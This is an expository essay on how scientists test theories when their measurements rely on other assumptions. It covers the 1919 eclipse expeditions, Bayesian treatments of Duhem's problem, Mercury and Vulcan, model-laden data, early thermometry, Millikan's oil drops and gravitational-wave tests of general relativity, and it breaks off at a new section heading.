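Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that the sun's gravity bends starlight, shifting the apparent position of a star at the sun's edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond, written ″, is 1/3600 of a degree). If light falls as ordinary matter does under Newton's law, the shift is half as large, 0.87″. Astronomers could see stars that close to the sun only during a total eclipse, so Frank Dyson, Britain's Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions for the eclipse of 29 May 1919.

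Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin went to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes, a wide-angle instrument called an astrographic and a backup with a 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer who already believed in relativity, took another astrographic to the island of Principe, off West Africa. Both parties photographed the stars around the sun on glass plates and compared these plates with others of the same stars taken at night.

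The shifts on the Sobral astrographic's plates were about a sixtieth of a millimetre, so a tiny fault in the instrument could produce or hide one. The most dangerous was a change of scale. If the telescope magnified slightly more by day than by night, every star would move outwards, much as gravity would move it. But gravity moves the stars nearest the sun most, whereas magnification moves the farthest ones most:

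outward shift = D/r + S × r

Here r is a star's distance from the sun's centre, in units of about three solar radii. D is the deflection at r = 1, and S is the change of scale. Given enough sharp stars at different distances, astronomers can solve for both. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, gave these results:

| Telescope | Plates used | Deflection at the sun's edge |
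|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 7 | 1.98″ ± 0.12″ |
| Principe astrographic | 2 | 1.61″ ± 0.30″ |
| Sobral astrographic | 16 | 0.93″ |

The ± figures are "probable errors", so random error alone has an even chance of exceeding them. The results from two telescopes roughly matched Einstein's prediction, and the result from the third was close to the Newtonian one. Dyson and colleagues gave the third result little weight.

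Their reason was that its images were blurred. The astrographic had been in focus two nights before the eclipse, and it was in focus again in July, though nobody had adjusted it. They blamed the sun's heat on the mirror that fed light into the telescope, but couldn't tell whether the heat had changed the scale or only smeared the stars. The plates gave them one reliable equation, in turns of the screw on their measuring machine:

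D + 0.24 × S = 0.0435

The blurred plates themselves gave an estimate of 0.082 for S, the change in scale. That makes D, the deflection, 0.024, or 0.93″ at the sun's edge. But if the mirror had not changed the scale, the only changes left were those due to the earth's atmosphere and motion, which made S 0.020 and D 0.039, or 1.52″. So the same sixteen plates favour Newton or Einstein depending on whether we accept the auxiliary hypothesis that the mirror left the scale unchanged.

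Many people have accused Eddington of throwing out the plates that conflicted with his view, a charge that goes back to a 1980 paper by the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour. Strevens also attributes the decision to Eddington in *The Essential Subjectivity of Science*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine*. He treats it as a judgement call, made with no rule to follow and no direct evidence that the telescope had measured too little bending.

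The archives point to Dyson instead. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, reports that Dyson's handwriting appears throughout the Sobral calculations and Eddington's nowhere. Eddington learned the 4-inch result by letter. Dyson was sceptical of relativity, and wrote in 1920 that "the result was contrary to my expectations". In *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), Kennefick quotes a draft in which Dyson averaged the two Sobral telescopes and got 1.83″, very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected "because it makes the mean come so near the truth", and the average does not appear in the published report. So Eddington had some influence on how the plates were reported, and he was calling Einstein's value "the truth" before the results were public, but he was arguing against a calculation that supported Einstein's prediction.

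The best evidence against bias is a note that the Sobral party made at 3 a.m. on 30 May, after developing four of the astrographic plates. It records the loss of focus and ends, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." Measurement at Greenwich didn't begin until September, so the astronomers distrusted the telescope months before anyone knew which theory its results would support. Strevens is right that the blur doesn't show the direction of the error, but it was direct evidence of a fault.

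Earman and Glymour's better complaint is that Dyson and Eddington kept the Principe plates, which were poor too. Eddington had only five stars, too few to solve for the scale, so he used the scale from plates he had taken at night of a different part of the sky. He admitted that he had earlier thought this too risky, but argued that the temperature on Principe hardly changed and that clouds had kept the sun off his mirror. Kennefick accepts that Eddington's enthusiasm may have made him keen to get a result from plates that another astronomer would have thrown away.

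Earman and Glymour also argued that the two astrographics were about equally precise. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, found a statistical mistake in this comparison. Earman and Glymour's figure of 0.48″ for Sobral is the spread among the results from individual plates, while their 0.45″ for Principe is the uncertainty of the final average, including possible faults that affect every plate alike. The spread among the Principe results was only 0.22″. If a hot mirror shifts every plate by the same amount, the spread between plates does not reveal the error.

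Leaving the plates out had less effect on the result than one would expect from the argument about it. If we keep all three results, accept 0.48″ as the error of the worst one, and weight each by the inverse square of its error (with the other errors converted to standard deviations of 0.18″ and 0.45″), the average is 1.82″. This is still much nearer to Einstein's value than to Newton's, because the 4-inch plates get most of the weight. The case for Einstein in 1919 therefore depended mostly on the assumption that the 4-inch telescope was sound.

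Later work supported Dyson's suspicion of the scale. In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates by machine and got 1.90″ ± 0.11″ from the 4-inch and 1.55″ ± 0.34″ from the astrographic. The second figure is two standard deviations from Newton's value, so it somewhat favours Einstein's prediction but doesn't rule out Newton's. American astronomers had already measured the deflection again at a 1922 eclipse in Australia, and their result agreed with Einstein's prediction. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody report that Dyson accepted only after this result that no hidden error had spoiled the 1919 results.

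### Dividing the blame with probabilities

We can't use logic alone to divide the blame for a failed prediction among our beliefs, but we can use Bayes' rule if we have credences for them. The philosopher John Dorling showed how in 1979 with a case from astronomy. Astronomers had observed that the moon was slowly speeding up in its orbit, and in the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the observed acceleration from Newton's theory. In 1853 John Couch Adams found an error in Laplace's calculation. With the error corrected, the theory explained only about half of the effect. Observations that had seemed to confirm Newton's theory now contradicted it, but hardly any astronomers gave it up. They came to blame the assumption that the tides were too weak to matter.

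Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.9 in the theory T and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption A, figures like Dorling's, and treats the two as independent. The result has probability 0 if both are true, 0.5 if A is false, and 0.05 if only T is false.

| Case | Prior | Probability of the result | Prior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
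| Only T false | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.203. T is true in only one of the surviving cases, so its posterior is 0.18 / 0.203, or 0.89. The posterior of A is 0.003 / 0.203, or 0.015. The failed prediction barely changes the probability of the theory but nearly refutes the auxiliary.

A second astronomer has the priors swapped, with a credence of 0.6 in the theory and 0.9 in the auxiliary. After the failed prediction, her credence in T falls to 0.44 and her credence in A to 0.26. Both astronomers saw the same result, agreed about how probable it was in each case, and followed the same rule. Their credences changed by different amounts because they started with different beliefs, and neither made a mistake.

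In the second calculation, the auxiliary's probability still falls more than the theory's because the result has a probability of only 0.05 if the theory is false and the auxiliary is true. That figure is low because no rival theory predicts the result. It should be higher when there is a good rival.

Strevens describes such a case. Darwin's theory of evolution needed an earth at least hundreds of millions of years old. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the temperature of rocks near Edinburgh that the earth had been cooling for only 20 to 40 million years. He assumed, among other things, that the earth was solid rock and that nothing was heating it from inside. A young earth would have warm rocks, so the rival view predicted the result well, and we can put 0.5 in place of 0.05. Suppose a biologist starts with a probability of 0.9 for evolution and 0.6 for Kelvin's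 assumptions. After the result, these become 0.78 and 0.13. A physicist who starts with 0.6 for evolution and 0.9 for the assumptions ends with 0.13 and 0.78. Their probabilities for evolution were 0.3 apart before the result and are 0.65 apart after it. The physicist reasoned correctly from his priors but reached the wrong answer, since the earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's assumptions were false because heat rises through the earth by slow churning as well as by conduction, and radioactive elements keep warming it.

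The obvious objection to Dorling's method is that it moves Duhem's problem into the choice of numbers. Strevens made a related criticism in an earlier paper, *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), where he argued that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem has none. Someone who doubts that evidence can bear on T separately from A would hardly grant figures like 0.5 and 0.05. Strevens's alternative uses only the logical part of the result, which is that T and A are not both true. For independent T and A this gives:

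new credence in T = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

If the credence is 0.9 in the theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary, the formula gives the theory a new credence of 0.36 / 0.46, or 0.78. Under this formula, a failed prediction can never raise the credence in a theory, and it lowers that credence only a little when people trust the theory much more than the auxiliary. The formula needs fewer numbers than Dorling's method, but it still needs the priors.

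Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who complained that probability theory had done nothing to explain the history of science. One reason for doubt is that no astronomer in the 1850s wrote down probabilities like Dorling's 0.9 and 0.6. Dorling showed that keeping Newton's theory could have been reasonable, but he didn't show why astronomers kept it. His result is still enough to show that blaming the auxiliary hypothesis is not always an excuse.

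### Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists could in principle protect a theory for ever by blaming an auxiliary assumption whenever a prediction fails. Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science progresses by refuting theories, allowed them to do this only if they then tried to test the new assumption. In 2011, neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, appeared to travel faster than light. Most physicists assumed the equipment was faulty instead of giving up relativity, and when the experimenters checked it, they found a loose cable.

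*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper along these lines, arguing that scientists can measure how well each auxiliary hypothesis has stood up to tests and use that to decide what to do. In *How to do Things With Theory*, Dethier (2019) argues that Duhem was wrong to treat auxiliaries as premises that have to be true, because scientists use them as tools, which have to be reliable. This doesn't remove Duhem's problem, since a claim that a tool is reliable can also be false, but it makes the problem easier because people can try a tool on a job where they already know the answer. Eddington did this when he photographed a part of the sky far from the sun, where there should have been no deflection, and found none. His test was incomplete, since he took those plates at night.

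The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated orbit. Le Verrier and, independently, Adams assumed that another planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet must be. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's prediction in September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted place. Gershman uses Neptune to show that an assumption made to save a theory can also lead to a discovery.

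Mercury's orbit did not match predictions either. The long axis of the orbit turns slowly around the sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier showed that it was turning faster than Newton's theory allowed, by an amount that later astronomers put at 43″ a century. He proposed a planet, or a group of small bodies, closer to the sun than Mercury. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported seeing a black dot cross the sun, and astronomers named the new planet Vulcan. They looked for it during eclipses and on the dates when it should have crossed the sun again. A few reported sightings, but nobody could confirm one, and photographs taken at eclipses in the early 1900s showed no such planet.

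In 1859 Vulcan was as reasonable a guess as Neptune had been, and arguably a better one, since the same idea had just worked. The difference came from the searches, which found Neptune but not Vulcan. Let T be Newton's theory and A the assumption that nothing unseen is pulling on Mercury. An astronomer with a credence of 0.9 in T and 0.6 in A, using the earlier probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, would conclude from Mercury's orbit that A is probably false and lose little confidence in T. But suppose that the failed searches, taken alone, would have raised the credence in A from 0.6 to 0.99. The same calculation then lowers the credence in T from 0.9 to 0.45.

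Few astronomers dropped Newton's theory at that point. Some blamed thin dust near the sun. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the theory so that gravity would weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. In 1915 Einstein derived the 43″ from general relativity without any planet. Newton's theory then had a rival that predicted the result, so the 0.05 has to go up. Raising it to 0.5 lowers the credence in Newton's theory to 0.08.

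## Can a measurement that assumes a theory still test it?

Astronomers used Newton's theory to find evidence against it in Mercury's orbit. The long axis of the orbit turns by about 575″ a century relative to the stars. Astronomers calculated from Newton's law that the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532″ of this, which left 43″ unexplained. Using Newton's law did not undermine the test, because Einstein's theory gives almost the same figure for the other planets' pull.

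Einstein thought that all observation depends on theory in a similar way. In 1926 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg told him that a good theory should mention only quantities that people can observe. Heisenberg remembered Einstein answering that "it is the theory which decides what we can observe" (Maudlin 2025, *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*). When something happens in an atom, an instrument reacts, and light from the instrument reaches the physicist's eye. The physicist must know how nature works at every step before claiming to have observed the atom. People who test a new law therefore rely on older laws to explain these steps. A problem arises when they also need the law they are testing to explain them.

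### From readings to phenomena

In many experiments the theory under test has little to do with the instruments. Bogen and Woodward (1988) explain why in *Saving the Phenomena*, using the melting point of lead as an example. An experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and notes the reading when the lead starts to melt. Repeated readings differ slightly because the lead is never quite pure, the sensor doesn't quite touch it, and the experimenter doesn't always notice the change at the same moment. Bogen and Woodward call the readings data and the melting point, about 327.5 °C, a phenomenon. A theory of how lead atoms hold together might explain why lead melts near 327.5 °C, but not why one particular reading was 327.9 °C.

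The experimenter still needs assumptions to get from the readings to the melting point. If the errors have many small, independent causes that push readings up as often as down, the average reading is a good estimate. Its uncertainty is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number, so 25 readings with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C give an uncertainty of 0.1 °C. But if the gap between sensor and lead makes every reading 0.4 °C too low, the average will be too low by the same amount. The spread of the readings won't reveal this, just as the spread of the Sobral plates couldn't reveal the error from a hot mirror.

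The estimate of lead's melting point depends on assumptions about sensors and errors, but not on any theory of lead atoms, so scientists can use it to test such a theory. An experimenter needs to know whether the inference from the readings is reliable, and Bogen and Woodward think that philosophers who argue about whether anyone really "observes" the melting point are asking the wrong question. That seems right for lead, though reliability is harder to show when the inference assumes the theory being tested.

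### Models inside the data

Scientists often use models before they have anything they would call a dataset. Bokulich, in *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, lists seven ways they do this, with examples mostly from the earth sciences.

| Category | What scientists do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Turn the quantity an instrument records into the one they want | Height of mercury into temperature |
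| Correction | Calculate unwanted influences and subtract them | The pull of nearby hills on a gravity meter |
| Interpolation | Estimate values where nobody took a measurement | Magnetic maps of ore deposits |
| Scaling | Carry results from one scale to another | Water flow in a small core of sediment, applied to a whole aquifer |
| Fusion | Combine records of different kinds | Ash layers and fossils in one timeline |
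| Assimilation | Combine measurements with a running forecast | Weather prediction |
| Synthetic data | Simulate records for which they know the right answer | Testing methods that correct the fossil record |

Converting a reading into a measurement can take far more theory than it does with a thermometer. To find the depth of an oil reservoir, geologists send a sound pulse into the ground and time its echo. If the echo returns after two seconds and sound travels through the rock at 3 km per second, the reservoir is 3 km down, but at 2.5 km per second it is only 2.5 km down. The speed depends on the rock, so geologists drill a few boreholes and build a model of the layers between them. The calculated depth is only as accurate as this model, but they couldn't calculate a depth without one.

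A correction can be larger than the effect scientists are looking for. Geologists measure small local differences in gravity, in milligals, to find dense rock or hidden faults. But gravity also varies by up to 5,000 milligals with latitude and by tens of milligals with the hills and valleys of a mountainous region, and it falls by about 0.31 milligals for every metre of height. (Bokulich's paper has 0.0386, presumably a misprint for 0.3086.) Geologists calculate all these effects and subtract them. The raw reading is purer in the sense that nobody has altered it, but geologists can learn almost nothing about the rock from it.

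Assimilation gives the more certain source more weight. Suppose a forecast model puts the temperature at 12 °C, give or take 2, and a thermometer reads 10 °C, give or take 1. Weighting each by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives a combined estimate of 10.4 °C, give or take 0.9, which is more precise than either alone.

Scientists can test such methods on synthetic data. Palaeontologists who estimate how many species lived at a given time must allow for animals that left no fossils. They can test a method of doing so by simulating a history with a known number of species, deleting most of the simulated fossils, and checking whether the method recovers that number. Passing this test doesn't prove that the method works on real fossils, but a method that fails is unlikely to do better on them.

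Bokulich concludes that data processed with models are often more reliable than raw data. *Using models to correct data*, which discusses the fossil record, argues that the purity of data is not a measure of their reliability. The taxonomy paper's examples include a conflict between climate models and data from satellites and weather balloons, which came up at a US congressional hearing in 2011. According to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, the models turned out to be mostly right and the early data mostly wrong.

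Leonelli (2019), in *What distinguishes data from models?*, argues that whether something counts as data depends on whether researchers use it as evidence or to represent a phenomenon, not on how much it has been processed. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, goes further and treats a statistical model and its data as parts of one system of beliefs. But a geologist can use a model of hills to correct gravity readings without assuming anything about the fault underneath, so it still matters which beliefs went into the data. Bokulich admits that some mixtures of models and data may be circular, but leaves others to work out which.

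### When is the reasoning circular?

Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, call reasoning inferentially circular if scientists use a measurement as evidence for a theory that was essential to producing the measurement. They think that relying on a theory does damage in two situations. The first is when the theory makes a contrary result impossible or very unlikely, whether or not the theory is true. The second is when nobody has an independent way to check the part of the procedure that relies on the theory.

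Bayes' rule shows why a measurement can test a theory only if a contrary result is possible. In the strep example, a positive result was strong evidence because only 5 percent of uninfected people test positive. If 90 percent of them did, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and a positive result would raise a credence of 0.5 to only 0.51. Likewise, a result that favours a theory is weak evidence if the experiment would produce it almost as often when the theory is false.

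Doboszewski and Elder borrow an example from Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the philosophy of experiment, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when they get hotter. A person using it could never find that mercury shrinks as it warms, because the thermometer indicates warming only when its mercury expands. But they could discover that water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. The remedy for mercury is to calibrate the thermometer against one that works differently, such as one based on the electrical resistance of a platinum wire. An alcohol thermometer would be a weaker check, since it also relies on expansion.

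### Thermometers before there was a temperature scale

Early thermometer makers had no platinum wires to calibrate against. Doboszewski and Elder point to Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, who describes the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter has to know the temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

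Chang argues that people started with an imperfect standard, used it to build a better instrument, and then used that instrument to correct the original standard. The first standard was touch, which is good enough to tell ice from boiling water. In the seventeenth century people had thermoscopes, tubes without numbers in which a liquid rose or fell. They trusted thermoscopes at first because the results mostly matched touch. But if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the liquid in a thermoscope settles at one level. So people began to trust the thermoscope over their hands.

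Thermoscopes also helped experimenters find fixed points, temperatures that are the same every time. Melting ice worked well. Boiling water was less steady, since its temperature depends on air pressure and even on the vessel. In the 1770s, a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended using the steam above the water instead.

With two fixed points, a maker could mark 0 and 100 on the tube and divide the space between them evenly. Thermometers made this way with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44, and one filled with water reads about 26. At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature.

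The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc compared thermometers filled with different liquids by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees. He thought the mixture should be at 50 degrees, and the mercury thermometer gave the closest reading. But he had to assume that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and nobody could check that without already having a good thermometer.

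In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. The test assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same design should give the same reading. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave readings that differed by several degrees. Thermometers that used the expansion of air agreed closely, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air.

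Air thermometers could have failed Regnault's test, as mercury ones did. But a design could pass and still be wrong if all thermometers of that design shared a fault. Physicists could check air thermometers more independently only after Kelvin defined temperature by the efficiency of an ideal heat engine, without reference to any particular substance.

### Oil drops and the ether

The American physicist Robert Millikan believed that electric charge comes in equal units, one for each electron, before he set out to measure the unit. He sprayed tiny drops of oil between two metal plates and timed a single drop as it fell under gravity and rose under an electric field. A falling drop soon reaches a steady speed, v₁, at which the drag of the air equals its weight. When Millikan switched on the field, the drop rose at another steady speed, v₂. Since drag is proportional to speed, the charge on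 the drop is:

charge = (weight / field strength) × (v₁ + v₂) / v₁

Sometimes a drop gained or lost charge, which changed only v₂. So the charges that one drop carried at different times were proportional to v₁ + v₂. If charge comes in equal units, the values of v₁ + v₂ must be in whole-number ratios, like 5 to 6 to 8. If it doesn't, they could be in any ratio, and Millikan's timings would have shown other ratios if there had been any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes James Woodward's argument that Millikan's belief in the electron gave him a reason to measure and a vocabulary for describing his results, but did not guarantee what those results would be.

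Millikan's value for the unit of charge depended on more assumptions than his evidence that such a unit exists. He calculated each drop's weight from its rate of fall, which required the viscosity of air. His figure for the viscosity was slightly wrong, which made his value for the electron's charge about 0.6 percent too low. The error did not affect the whole-number ratios between charges on the same drop, because the viscosity cancels out when we compare them.

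What Millikan did with his results afterwards is more worrying. On 16 April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside his data for the second drop of the day. Then he calculated the charge, found that it didn't fit his other values, and wrote "Won't work". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he published neither the result nor his reason for leaving it out.

An apparatus that can produce results contrary to a theory doesn't help test it if the experimenter discards those results. If Millikan had discarded every measurement that disagreed with his theory, his published data would have fitted the theory whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio would have been 1, so the data would have been no evidence for the theory. Discarding one drop is far from that, and a scientist can have good reasons to do so, such as dust or a draught, but disagreement with the theory is not one of them.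 We can trust Millikan's conclusion mainly because many other people have since measured the charge of the electron by other methods.

The American physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley also assumed a theory, and their experiment came out against it. In 1887 they set out to measure the earth's speed through the ether, the same experiment that Dayton Miller later repeated. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and brought them back together, which produced a pattern of bright and dark bands. If the earth moves through the ether at speed v, light should take slightly longer along the arm that points in the direction of motion. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the arms, so the bands should move:

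shift = 2L/λ × v²/c²

Here L is the length of each arm, about 11 metres, λ is the wavelength of the light, and c is its speed. If v is the earth's speed around the sun, v²/c² is a hundred-millionth, and the shift should have been about 0.4 of a band. Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of that.

The philosopher Ronald Laymon, whose analysis the Encyclopedia summarises, noticed a further assumption. To save the ether, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move, by just enough to cancel the shift. Anyone calculating the expected shift had to assume something about this shrinkage, because the calculation uses the length of the arms, L. But the shrinkage would change L by only half of a hundred-millionth, which makes no practical difference to the expected shift of 0.4. When Morley and Miller later tested the shrinkage itself,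 they too measured their arms as if it didn't happen. The test was still fair, because either assumption would have given practically the same expected shift.

### Gravitational waves

General relativity predicts that violent events such as the collision of two black holes send out gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space very slightly as they pass. The LIGO detectors in the United States are much larger versions of Michelson's apparatus. On 14 September 2015 they recorded a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres in the length of their arms. Physicists attributed the change to two black holes that spiralled together and merged, and named the event GW150914.

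Relativity helps physicists to find such signals in the first place. The detectors' output is mostly noise, so physicists calculate in advance what the waves from many possible mergers would look like. They check these predictions, called templates, against computer simulations based on Einstein's equations, and then compare each template with the data:

match = ⟨data, template⟩ / √⟨template, template⟩

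The angle brackets mean multiplying the two signals frequency by frequency, giving less weight to frequencies where the detector is noisy, and adding up the results. Noise mostly cancels out in the sum, but a real wave with the template's shape does not. A wave with a different shape gets a lower score, so the search may miss it.

Other programs provide an independent check at this stage by searching, without a template, for a burst of extra power that arrives in at least two detectors at about the same time. They also found GW150914, though with less confidence, because they more easily misclassify bursts of noise as signals.

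The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations tested relativity on 91 gravitational-wave signals in *GWTC-4.0* (2026). They used only signals that at least two detectors had recorded and that noise would imitate less than once in a thousand years. They acknowledged that this rule might favor signals that obey relativity, but replied that a signal could also qualify through a search without templates. That is only a partial answer, because they say this search works best for heavy black holes. A signal from lighter ones that departs from relativity could still be missing from the 91.

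Interpreting a signal is a bigger problem than finding it. Physicists infer the masses and spins of the black holes by asking which values would produce the recorded gravitational wave according to relativity. No one has a way to do this without a theory of gravity, and the black holes give off no light, so no one can examine them by other means. If physicists then use these masses and spins to confirm relativity, the reasoning is circular, with no independent check. Doboszewski and Elder consider this the most severe of the cases they discuss.

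Physicists have two main ways to check a single signal for departures from relativity. In one, the residuals test, they subtract the best-fitting template from the data and check whether anything but noise remains. If relativity described the waves badly, part of the signal should remain. *Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Ground-Based Detectors and Pulsar-Timing Arrays* (2024) reports that stronger signals in an earlier catalogue did not leave stronger remainders, which they would have done if the templates missed a fixed share of every wave.

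The residuals test could come out against relativity only if relativity were very wrong. Johnson-McDaniel, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the relation between gravitational wave tests of general relativity*, ran the standard tests on synthetic signals that violate relativity. In one, the merging black holes lost so much energy that the final one kept only 86 percent of their mass and had a spin of 0.30, where relativity gives 95 percent and 0.68. The remainder after subtraction looked almost the same as for a signal that obeyed relativity, because the fitting program absorbed most of the difference by adjusting the masses and spins. Only signals that no longer resembled merging black holes failed the test. So the test's likelihood ratio is close to 1 for many of the ways in which relativity might be false.

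The other test did detect that synthetic signal. Physicists divide the signal into a low-frequency part, from the black holes spiralling inwards, and a high-frequency part, from the merger and its aftermath. For GW150914 the division was at 132 Hz, according to *Parameterized and Consistency Tests of Gravity with Gravitational Waves* (2019). They use relativity to work out the mass and spin of the final black hole from each part separately, then compare:

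difference in mass = 2 × (mass from low part − mass from high part) / (sum of the two)

Both answers assume relativity, but the assumption does not force them to agree. Regnault's thermometers had to pass the same kind of test. For those of the 91 signals that are strong enough to compare, the two masses differ by 0 percent, give or take about 7, and the two spins by −5 percent, give or take 11.

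Agreement doesn't prove that relativity is right, since an error might affect both parts equally. Nor would disagreement prove it wrong, because an auxiliary hypothesis could be at fault, as in Duhem's problem. Most templates, for example, assume that the black holes have nearly circular orbits. *Effect of Ignoring Eccentricity in Testing General Relativity with Gravitational Waves* (2023) describes synthetic signals that obeyed relativity exactly but came from stretched orbits. When analysts assumed circular orbits, the signals appeared to contradict relativity at the 99 percent level or higher.

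### Five ways to rely less on a theory

Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies that scientists use when they can't avoid relying on a theory. Each protects against only some errors.

The independent evidence strategy is to measure the same thing in a different way. In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, published the first image of a black hole, at the centre of the galaxy M87. Its team estimated the black hole's mass in three ways and got about 6.5 billion times the mass of the sun each time. But all three relied on the same library of simulations, which assume relativity, so their agreement is only weak evidence for relativity. The movements of stars and gas near the black hole are better checks because they don't depend on the simulations. Earlier studies had estimated its mass at about 6.2 billion suns from the stars and 3.5 billion from the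 gas, so independent evidence can also leave scientists with a disagreement to explain. Scientists have no second way to measure a single pair of merging black holes.

Scientists who use the weakening strategy vary their assumptions, see how much the result changes, and widen the error bars to match. The M87 team did something similar when it blurred the images from several programs to match the least sharp one. Wider error bars cover only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary. For merging black holes, Doboszewski and Elder think the strategy would weaken the results too much, because estimates of mass and spin that barely depended on the theory would contain little information.

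The explicit strategy is to calculate what a particular rival theory predicts and compare it with the data. The M87 team did this for wormholes and for boson stars, hypothetical dense objects that have no horizon. This works well, but only for rivals that someone has worked out. With gravitational waves, even known rivals are difficult to test this way. In 2021, according to Johnson-McDaniel and colleagues, simulations of them were not yet good enough to provide a single wave for checking the tests.

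In the generic effect strategy, physicists look for something that many rival theories would produce, so they don't need a full rival theory. For instance, if the object left by a merger had a surface instead of a horizon, it might reflect some of the gravitational waves and cause faint echoes. The third paper in the collaborations' *GWTC-4.0* (2026) set found no evidence of echoes. This result counts against objects with reflective surfaces, but not against rivals that produce no echoes or echoes too faint to detect.

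In parameterization, physicists add adjustable numbers to relativity's templates. Each number is zero if relativity is right, and they check whether the data favour some other value. This can reveal a departure that nobody has a theory for, if it looks roughly like a small change to relativity. In the synthetic signal with too much energy loss, the adjusted number should have been about −14. Two versions of the test correctly ruled out zero but could not identify what was wrong. Both gave a value much closer to zero than −14, because they varied one number while the signal differed from relativity in many ways.

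The collaborations' most suspicious result in real data comes from a test of this kind, which allows the vibrations of the final black hole to differ from relativity's prediction. When they combined many signals, relativity's value lay near the edge of the range that the data allow, at the 98.6 or 99.3 percent level depending on the method. Adding one very clear signal from January 2025 lowered these figures to 92.2 and 96.2 percent. The collaborations attribute the result partly to having few signals. This seems reasonable, since we should expect about one of 19 different tests to look odd at the 95 percent level by chance. But an analyst who gives some rival to relativity a higher probability than they do would want more signals before dismissing the result.

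### Undoing old assumptions

Scientists don't always have to decide which assumptions to trust when they make a measurement, as long as they keep a record. The philosopher Nora Boyd argues for an "enriched" view of evidence, in which the evidence includes the original records, every processed version of them, and notes on how people collected and processed them, including the theories they assumed. Someone who rejects one of those theories can go back to a version made before it was used and process the records again. Norton's "winding back" needs the same records. Astronomers could remeasure the 1919 eclipse plates sixty years later only because Greenwich had kept them.

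In their earlier catalogues, the gravitational-wave collaborations handled the uncertainty in the detectors' calibration incorrectly. Because they still had the original data, they could rerun several of the tests, and the results barely changed. For some older signals, the residuals test and the comparison of low and high frequencies still use the incorrect method, which the collaborations plan to replace.

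Bogen and Woodward thought that data, unlike phenomena, stay tied to the experiment that produced them. Leonelli disagrees, arguing that people can put data to new uses if they prepare them well. She has studied how archivists and database curators prepare data for reuse, especially in biology.

Babylonian astronomers, whose records have travelled further than most, wrote down eclipses on clay tablets because they thought that eclipses foretold events. In 2016 the astronomers Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk used records like these to study the earth's rotation, which is slowing down. They found that the day grows longer by about 1.8 milliseconds a century. This sounds far too small to matter, but it accumulates. Over T centuries of 36,525 days each, the earth falls behind a perfect clock by:

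½ × 0.0018 seconds × 36,525 × T²

Over twenty centuries, the gradual lengthening of the day adds up to a difference of about 13,000 seconds, or more than three and a half hours. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so an eclipse that long ago took place about 55 degrees of longitude from where it would have if the day had always had its present length. Geophysicists can therefore use a tablet that records an eclipse at Babylon to measure the earth's rotation. They need to read cuneiform, convert the calendar and know how the Babylonians measured time. They don't need to share the astronomers' belief that eclipses foretell events, which explains why the astronomers were watching but had no effect on whether the sky went dark.

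Keeping good records is harder when the people who make data don't know who will use them. Bokulich and Wendy Parker argue that scientists should judge processed data by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. Wallis (2026) objects, with an example from research on microbes, that this may not work when one group produces the data and another uses them. Babylonian astronomers recorded the times of eclipses, which geophysicists later needed, but the geophysicists could not have told them what to record.

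## Do people given the same data reach the same conclusion?

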